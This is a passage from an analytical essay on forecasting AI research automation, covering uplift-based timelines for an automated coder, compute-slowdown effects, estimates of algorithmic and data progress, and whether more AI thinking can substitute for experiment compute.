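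The shape of the horizon curve has an even larger effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters, the one that controls whether doublings get faster, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters, partly because complicated models are easier to overfit to past data.

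### Using productivity instead of task length

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

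They explain the method with a simple version that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If $U_0$ is today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which a company has an automated coder, and $T$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$T \log_2 \frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these estimates, reaching an automated coder would take $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

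Subtracting 1 from uplift makes the doubling time much shorter. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, doubling about every four months. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the two-month figure to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed the release of an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo's five-month figure also reflects the opinions of researchers who thought the trend was slower.

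The employees may be overestimating how much AI helps them. Overestimating by a constant proportion would not greatly change the doubling time, but it would change the starting point. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, with Kokotajlo's other estimates, delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder from May 2028 to spring 2030. The uplift required for the automated coder matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months.

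The full model lets the doubling time of uplift minus 1 shrink as AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks. It also adjusts for changes in the growth of chips, staff and AI assistance. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three and could have leaned towards the same date each time, even without calculating the results beforehand.

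### Research after the automated coder

An automated coder removes the shortage of programmers, but a company still has to decide which experiments to run and find the computing power to run them. The AI Futures model treats coding labour and experiment compute as complementary inputs, so even unlimited coding labour produces only a limited number of useful experiments. The model then multiplies the result by research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and interpret them correctly.

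AI keeps gaining research taste as effective compute rises. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers' taste yields about four times as much progress from the same experiments as a typical researcher's, so an AI system that improved from typical to best would make the same gain. Better taste produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so further improve taste and coding. As in the Jones model, progress accelerates only if this loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

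Earlier versions let improvements take effect at once. The August version added a delay by simulating the leading model's training run, because a company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a model with it. This change made very fast acceleration less likely.

The supply of chips grows in this model, but the forecasters enter that growth themselves. The model does not include AI designing better hardware or speeding up factories, and a more profitable AI company does not automatically get more chips. In their published forecasts, Lifland and Halstead use personal judgement to adjust the simulation's results for some of these effects. Lifland shortens the time from the automated coder to the most capable systems, and Halstead limits how long that period can last.

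### The latest medians and their condition

In August 2026, the three forecasters gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They largely share a model, yet their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by forty.

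In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the best human team, in 2027. This stage normally comes after the automated coder, so Lifland's expected date for the coder must have moved at least two years earlier in three months. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

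METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of their conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Since one such estimate moved the forecast by two years, a better one could easily move it again.

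Other observers changed their views in the same direction, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people have begun to treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows it down by much. Neither set accounts for the possibility that governments or companies will substantially slow progress. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by a certain date on this condition, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. The forecasters think the condition makes their forecasts more informative, but people often cite the medians without mentioning it.

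The latest dates fall long after the medians because growth in computing power and human research staff slows over time in the model, as the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader. AI either reaches the required level within a few years, while both are still growing quickly, or takes much longer to make the remaining progress.

### If computing power grows more slowly

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay the trend in time horizons. They start from the observation that time horizons and the computing power used for research and training both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

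Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones model, with experiment compute as the only input to research. Write $\gamma$ for the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute, and $g_C$ for the growth rate of training compute. If experiment compute grows at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency grows at $r\,g_C$ in the long run. The horizon therefore grows at

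$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

As long as $\gamma$ and $r$ stay the same, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. Slower growth in computing power reduces both the size of training runs and the rate at which researchers find better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\gamma$ is constant. They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes trained using the same methods. If $\gamma$ is constant, a graph of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should have the same slope everywhere. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

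The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the largest ones had relatively little data for their size. After a correction for this, the single slope explained 95% of the variation. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited. They had estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The test also covers only the first part of the model and can't show whether experiment compute controls the pace of algorithmic progress.

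The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power up to 2030, and assumes that the amount of compute each dollar buys will keep growing at the past rate. On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

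The delay is longer for more distant milestones, because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one that was due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. AI always reaches an 80% horizon of a given length after the 50% horizon of the same length, so the 80% horizon is delayed longer.

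Horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend, which changes the forecast considerably. A working month is about 167 hours, and the best public model of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which leaves 3.8 doublings. Even at seven months each, these would finish in spring 2028, around the time the slowdown was due to start. At four months each, they would finish in spring 2027. The 80% horizon, at 1.5 hours, had 6.8 doublings to go. At four months each it would reach a month in spring 2028, and at seven months in early 2030, so it could still run into the slowdown. (METR's current tasks are too short to confirm a horizon of a month if it does arrive.)

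The faster growth also gives some reason to doubt the model's central assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research. As Whitfill and colleagues explain, this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If AI labour is already speeding up research, as METR concluded about Anthropic, horizons can grow faster without faster growth in compute.

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds human labour as an input, which reduces the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose $r = 1$, labour and experiment compute have equal weight, and both had been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour keeps growing as before, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to about 11, rather than to 14 as it would without the labour input. Including AI labour in that input would shorten the doubling time further if AI labour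 grew faster than human staff did. Slower compute growth would still lengthen the doubling time, though by less, because it would hold back training runs and experiments.

The models in this group differ mainly in what they leave outside the calculation:

| Model | Fixed or supplied from outside | Grows inside the model | What it measures | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Effective compute needed for full automation | Spending on AI, chips, algorithms, output | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Median of about three years |
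| *GATE* | The user's settings, including how much effective compute automation needs | Investment, chips, algorithms, automation, output | Paths of investment, automation and economic growth | No single date |
| Davidson and colleagues | Extent of automation in each sector, strength of the links | Technology in several sectors, output that pays for research | Whether and when growth becomes explosive | Singularity within six years, with full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere |
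| Lifland and colleagues | Growth of chips and human staff, no deliberate slowdown | Algorithms, AI coding, research taste | Arrival of an automated coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projected compute, elasticity of the horizon | Algorithms, in proportion to compute | Arrival of a one-month time horizon | 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% reliability, seven years' delay at 80% |

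## How fast algorithms improve, and whether the gains carry over

Davidson and Houlden start from a software doubling time of three months, and Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months. Published estimates for the main training run are closer to eight months. A tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten months if efficiency doubles every three months, but more than two years if it doubles every eight. The figures differ so much partly because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly.

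### What compute does not explain

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by estimating how much of a capability gain extra training compute would explain and crediting the rest to better algorithms. Suppose a year's improvement equals what 12 times the compute would have achieved with the old methods. If developers used four times as much compute, algorithmic efficiency tripled, doubling every 7.6 months. If they used five times as much, efficiency rose only 2.4-fold, doubling every 9.5 months. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a developer used, and any error in the guess changes the measured rate of algorithmic progress.

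Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this calculation with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They write a model's capability score as

$$S = k\ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much the score rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$.

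The estimate depends heavily on $k$. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because with a lower $k$ more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The remainder also includes anything else that raises scores without adding to the recorded compute. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% as much compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason, but outsiders can't always tell which models were distilled. Training aimed at popular benchmarks has a similar effect, since it raises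 scores more than ability on other tasks.

### From threefold to tenfold a year

Much later work relies on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a formula to results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, better algorithms make each parameter and each word of training data more effective every year. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year.

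This estimate covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the compute-slowdown forecast, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

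Estimates for the whole training process are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill and colleagues, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the same study at threefold and classes it as mostly pretraining. Anson Ho, who wrote that essay and worked on both of the studies above, puts his best guess at tenfold, though he is not confident in it. That figure is arithmetically plausible, since efficiency would rise ninefold if pretraining and post-training each contributed a factor of three, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to check post-training's contribution.

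| Estimate | Training covered | Gain per year | Doubling time | Range of doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process, or mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 2 to 12 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2 months to never |
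| Epoch AI essay | Whole process | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2 to 12 months |

(The last range is an 80% interval based on judgement. The first has widened since 2024, because a recalculation with newer data gave 2 to 21 months.)

These central figures cover different parts of training, so a forecaster can't simply average them. The choice among them affects $r$ as well as the starting speed. With the same growth in research effort, replacing threefold with tenfold roughly doubles any $r$ calculated from the ratio of growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold when they estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

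### Gains that appear only at large scale

Such estimates generally assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They changed one component of a transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model tracks word order, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

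They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, all the tested improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate reductions gives 21.7. Published estimates for three improvements they did not test bring the total to about 76. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

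Scale can explain much of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low standard of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Refinements made to the transformer after 2017, by contrast, saved about the same proportion at every size. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about $10^{22}$ operations, gave this breakdown:

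| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two gains grow with compute, and they account for 88% of the doublings. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years means a doubling about every 11 months. For a small training run of $10^{16}$ operations, the gain over the same years was only about 20-fold, or one doubling every two and a half years, which is slower than the improvement in computer chips.

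If gains depend on scale, a doubling time for algorithms also depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. The advantage over LSTMs grows without any new discoveries because training compute for notable models rises about 4.1-fold a year. If compute rose only twofold a year, the doubling time measured against LSTMs would lengthen to about 34 months.

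The exact figures are uncertain because the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper, which the Epoch AI essay quotes, extrapolated ten times further and found a gain of over 20,000-fold. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings could narrow the gap with transformers. The broader finding is more robust, since the two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the doublings when the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers is 25% larger or smaller.

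### If compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what such dependence could do. Let $A$ be the level of algorithms and $T$ the training compute, and suppose that

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)\times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability only while $A$ is below $T$. Once $A$ reaches $T$, there is too little compute to take advantage of them. In the table, algorithms and compute both double every year, but compute stops growing after year 2.

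| Year | $T$ | $A$ | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 | 512 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 |

Capability doubles every six months at first, then every twelve, and stops growing after year 4. Automating research in year 2 wouldn't raise the final level. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, capability would reach 1,024 in under three months instead of two years, but it would still stop there.

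The same formula shows how the usual calculation can mistake growth in compute for algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers had found excellent algorithms long ago, so that $A$ is far above $T$ and capability equals $T^2$. Someone who divides capability by compute to measure algorithmic efficiency gets $T$. If compute doubles every year, measured efficiency also doubles every year, even if researchers discover nothing new.

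Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence that past progress favoured large training runs, but explain it differently. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. They also couldn't have tested large-scale methods without the compute. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have different incentives and might find different algorithms, as academic groups with small budgets do to some extent today.

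This is a fair objection to assuming that the past pattern must continue. Academic groups have had the incentive for years, though, and the 20-fold gain at small scale is not encouraging. But Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested methods that became widely used, so they could have missed good small-scale methods that large developers ignored. Ho suspects that improvements big enough to replace growth in compute are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them already, but he doesn't rule them out.

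### Better data counted as better algorithms

Scale cannot explain all of the improvement either. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 essay even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter text heavily, generate more of it with other models, aim it at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars a year on data. A model trained on better data needs less compute to reach a given score, so the usual method counts the saving as algorithmic progress.

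Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Updating the data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and updating the recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

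Together, the 2025 data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, doubling it every 18 months. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But 1.57-fold annual growth compounds to about 15-fold over six years, a third of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give. The savings therefore overlap a good deal, and the credit given to data depends partly on which change one counts first.

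Data clearly accounts for part of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, but the three-to-one ratio may not hold for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen training text, while a large one can absorb more mediocre text without much harm. Many changes to recipes also kept large training runs from breaking down, a problem that hardly matters in an experiment this small. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study, at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although that study's own new collection did considerably better.

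### Whether data limits the loop

If better data produced much of the past progress, recursive self-improvement may depend on an input that runs out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are subsets of the same archive of web pages, and researchers can filter a fixed archive only so far. Experts can write better examples than the web contains, but they can't easily demonstrate skills beyond their own. Once AI systems are better researchers than people, they will have to produce better training data than people can.

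There are also reasons to expect AI to help with the data shortage. An automated researcher can train small models on different data and see which does best, so the kind of work that improved data after 2019 might be relatively easy to automate. The 2024 estimates can also be read as showing that most algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data, which would make data less of a constraint. Ho, who helped make those estimates, considers this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting method sometimes reversed the result.

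Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that data would slow the loop without stopping its acceleration. The two main obstacles it identifies are the difficulty of improving data beyond human quality and AI's need for many examples. For instance, today's models can work with the transformer because people have written many tutorials and programs for it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI may be worse at working with the replacement than with the transformer.

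Forethought argues that these obstacles make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the earlier case with $r = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, successive doublings take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months. If data problems make each doubling take 50% longer, they take 9, 7.8 and 6.8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

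That conclusion assumes that the handicap stays constant. In the same example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by more than 15% with every doubling would turn the acceleration into a slowdown. The handicap could grow if AI systems needed more and more computing time to produce data better than their own previous best. No one has measured this, because developers have only begun to train on data of that quality. Forethought also concedes that a shortage of data about research judgement could delay the automation of research. It treats dependence on training compute as a separate problem, but concedes that this could plausibly block an explosion altogether.

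### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

The feedback loop needs only the capabilities that help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities narrow and distinguish them from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can often check whether an algorithm has improved, so AI could keep improving at this work while making slow progress at managing a company or running a clinical trial.

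Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 7%, so the loop is accelerating, but also makes further efficiency gains 13% less useful for broad capabilities. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 7% with each doubling, because $1.07 \times 0.87 \approx 0.93$. During such a period, a time horizon measured on automatically scored software tasks could double faster and faster but be weak evidence of AI's progress in other work.

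Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress. Forethought points out that methods of learning often transfer between fields even when a trained model does not. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the method used to train it, can master both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images and sound. If AI found a way to learn from as few examples as people need, it could learn other jobs quickly. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience.

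These examples make transfer plausible, but each new task still needed its own training. AlphaZero could practise Go against itself because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, which most jobs lack. Forethought acknowledges that companies may also refuse to share recordings of their work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

### Growth spurts

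Recall the temporary spurt that can follow when AI improves only one of two parts of training. If the parts have efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, their compute costs add up, so overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

The elasticity of $A$ with respect to $A_2$ equals the second part's share of the total compute. If that part uses 95% of the compute, making it 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.95%. As that part needs less compute, its share shrinks, and so does the benefit of improving it further.

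In the next table, AI improves only the second part, which initially uses 95 of the 100 units of compute. Its first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Doublings of $A_2$ | Months since the start | Compute for part 1 | Compute for part 2 | Overall doubling time during this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5 | 47.5 | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 10.8 | 5 | 23.8 | 5.5 months |
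| 3 | 14.6 | 5 | 11.9 | 5.0 months |
| 4 | 17.7 | 5 | 5.9 | 4.9 months |
| 5 | 20.2 | 5 | 3.0 | 5.4 months |
| 6 | 22.1 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.6 months |
| 7 | 23.7 | 5 | 0.7 | 9.0 months |

For almost 18 months, the overall doubling time gets shorter, reaching 4.9 months. After that, at most a further 2.2-fold gain is possible, however good AI becomes at improving the second part, because the first part still needs its five units. Someone who extended the 4.9-month doubling time would predict a 5.5-fold gain over the next year alone. The example optimistically assumes that the second part improves faster and faster throughout, because in a real loop, slower overall progress would also produce less capable AI researchers.

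Some parts of training also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its performance. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements.

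Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as when the only goal is to make a program run faster. Checking a new model architecture takes more, especially if its advantage appears only in a large training run.

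## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

If an idea needs a large training run to test it, a company with a million AI researchers may still have to wait for chips. This is the basis of a common objection to a software intelligence explosion:

1. Researchers need both thinking and experiments to find better algorithms, because theory alone rarely tells them which ideas will work.
2. AI can multiply the thinking a thousandfold or more.
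3. The computing power for experiments grows much more slowly.
4. Progress therefore can't go much faster than the experiments do.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the objection but counts it among the strongest. A defender of the explosion might argue that AI researchers could keep up a fast pace by wasting less compute. The sceptic replies that this helps only until the experiments are as well designed as they can be. After that, progress slows because each improvement still takes more experiments than the last.

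The first three steps are fairly safe. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, although nobody outside the company knows the starting level. But the conclusion also assumes that extra thinking is a poor replacement for experiments. Someone who spends a month choosing one good experiment might learn as much as someone who runs ten careless ones, in which case the shortage of chips would matter less.

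### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how well two inputs replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. Write $E$ for experiment compute and $L$ for research labour, human or AI, and set both to 1 at their present levels. Research effort $F$ is then

$$F = \big(wE^{\rho} + (1-w)L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $w$ is the weight on compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to the logistic function in METR's curves.) If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs uses $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. The inputs are complements if $\sigma$ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. At exactly one, the formula becomes $F = E^{w}L^{1-w}$.

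Suppose that labour rises 1,000-fold, experiment compute stays the same, and the weights are equal:

- With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\rho$ is $-1$ and $F = 1/(0.5 + 0.0005) \approx 2$.
- With $\sigma = 1$, $F = \sqrt{1000} \approx 32$.
- With $\sigma = 2$, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $F = (0.5 + 0.5 \times 31.6)^2 \approx 266$.

The same thousandfold increase in thinking can therefore double research effort or multiply it by 266, depending on $\sigma$. The next table shows more values of $\sigma$, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

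| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Upper limit | $r$ needed for acceleration at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1,001 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | none | 1.03 |

When $\sigma$ is below one, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so compute alone limits how fast progress can get. Epoch AI used 0.7 in its version of the objection, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. According to Forethought, estimates from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and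 100 times.

The last column follows from the rule that when 1% more labour adds 1% to research effort, self-sustaining acceleration requires $r$ above one. With $\sigma = 1$ and equal weights, 1% more labour adds only 0.5%, so $r$ must exceed two. With $\sigma$ below one, each extra 1% of labour adds less as labour accumulates, so the required $r$ keeps rising. Whitfill and Wu conclude that lasting acceleration on fixed compute then requires ideas to get easier to find over time. They find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

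Forethought thinks $\sigma$ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so the bottleneck would have little effect in the early stages. The table partly supports this, because a tenfold rise in labour multiplies effort by about three at both values. After a thousandfold rise, however, effort is multiplied by 10 if $\sigma$ is 0.83 and by 32 if it is 1, and the $r$ needed for acceleration is five at the lower value and two at the higher. A company could therefore get a large speed-up from automating its research even if each later doubling took longer than the one before.

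### How much of the money buys experiments

The weights on compute and labour matter as well as $\sigma$. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59 to 75% of research spending at OpenAI, and they use two thirds as its weight. A thousandfold rise in labour then multiplies effort by 1.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, by 10 if it is 1, and by 126 if it is 2.

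Two other figures are consistent with two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Gemini researcher at Google DeepMind who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times as fast, which is an elasticity of 0.70, because $10^{0.70} \approx 5$.

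But the researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by only 40%, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.22. If compute and labour were complements, losing nine tenths of the compute should slow research more than a tenfold increase would speed it up. Either they are not complements over this range or, more likely, such guesses are too rough to show whether they are. Financial accounts don't help much yet, since Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

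With $\sigma = 1$ and a weight of two thirds on compute, $r$ has to exceed three. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates of $r$ by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. They also estimate $r$ from OpenAI's inputs after ChatGPT's launch, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With efficiency rising threefold a year, these figures give an $r$ of about 0.96 before the division and 0.32 after it.

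Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction in their simulation. They gave labour and compute equal weights but cut $r$ by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, because experiment compute would stop growing. If experiment compute had grown as fast as labour in the past, equal weights would imply halving $r$. With their other adjustments unchanged, the median starting value would be 0.8 instead of 1.2, and the median run would never accelerate.

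Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion in research compute spending on final runs, or roughly 10%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their research costs when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

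Experiments account for at most the remaining 77 to 90% of spending, which also covers generating training data and training models that the companies never release. Their share of actual calculations is probably lower, because chips often sit idle between experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

These figures can support either side. Companies probably wouldn't buy so many experiments if more thinking could replace them, but a company that spends nine dollars on exploration for every dollar on a final run may also have a lot of waste to cut. One test is whether companies that can copy the leaders need less exploration, since they can learn what works without running all the experiments themselves. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Without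 the Hailuo family of models, MiniMax's share for final runs would also be about 12%.

Experiment compute is not fixed, either. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals include chips that serve customers, so experiment compute may be growing at a different rate. If it grew as fast as total spending, research effort could grow three- or fourfold a year even if thinking could not replace experiments at all. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that progress can become much faster than it is now, but not a reason to expect it to stop.

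### Inferring substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies minimized their costs, the amount of compute they bought per employee should have followed

$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{employees}} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}$$

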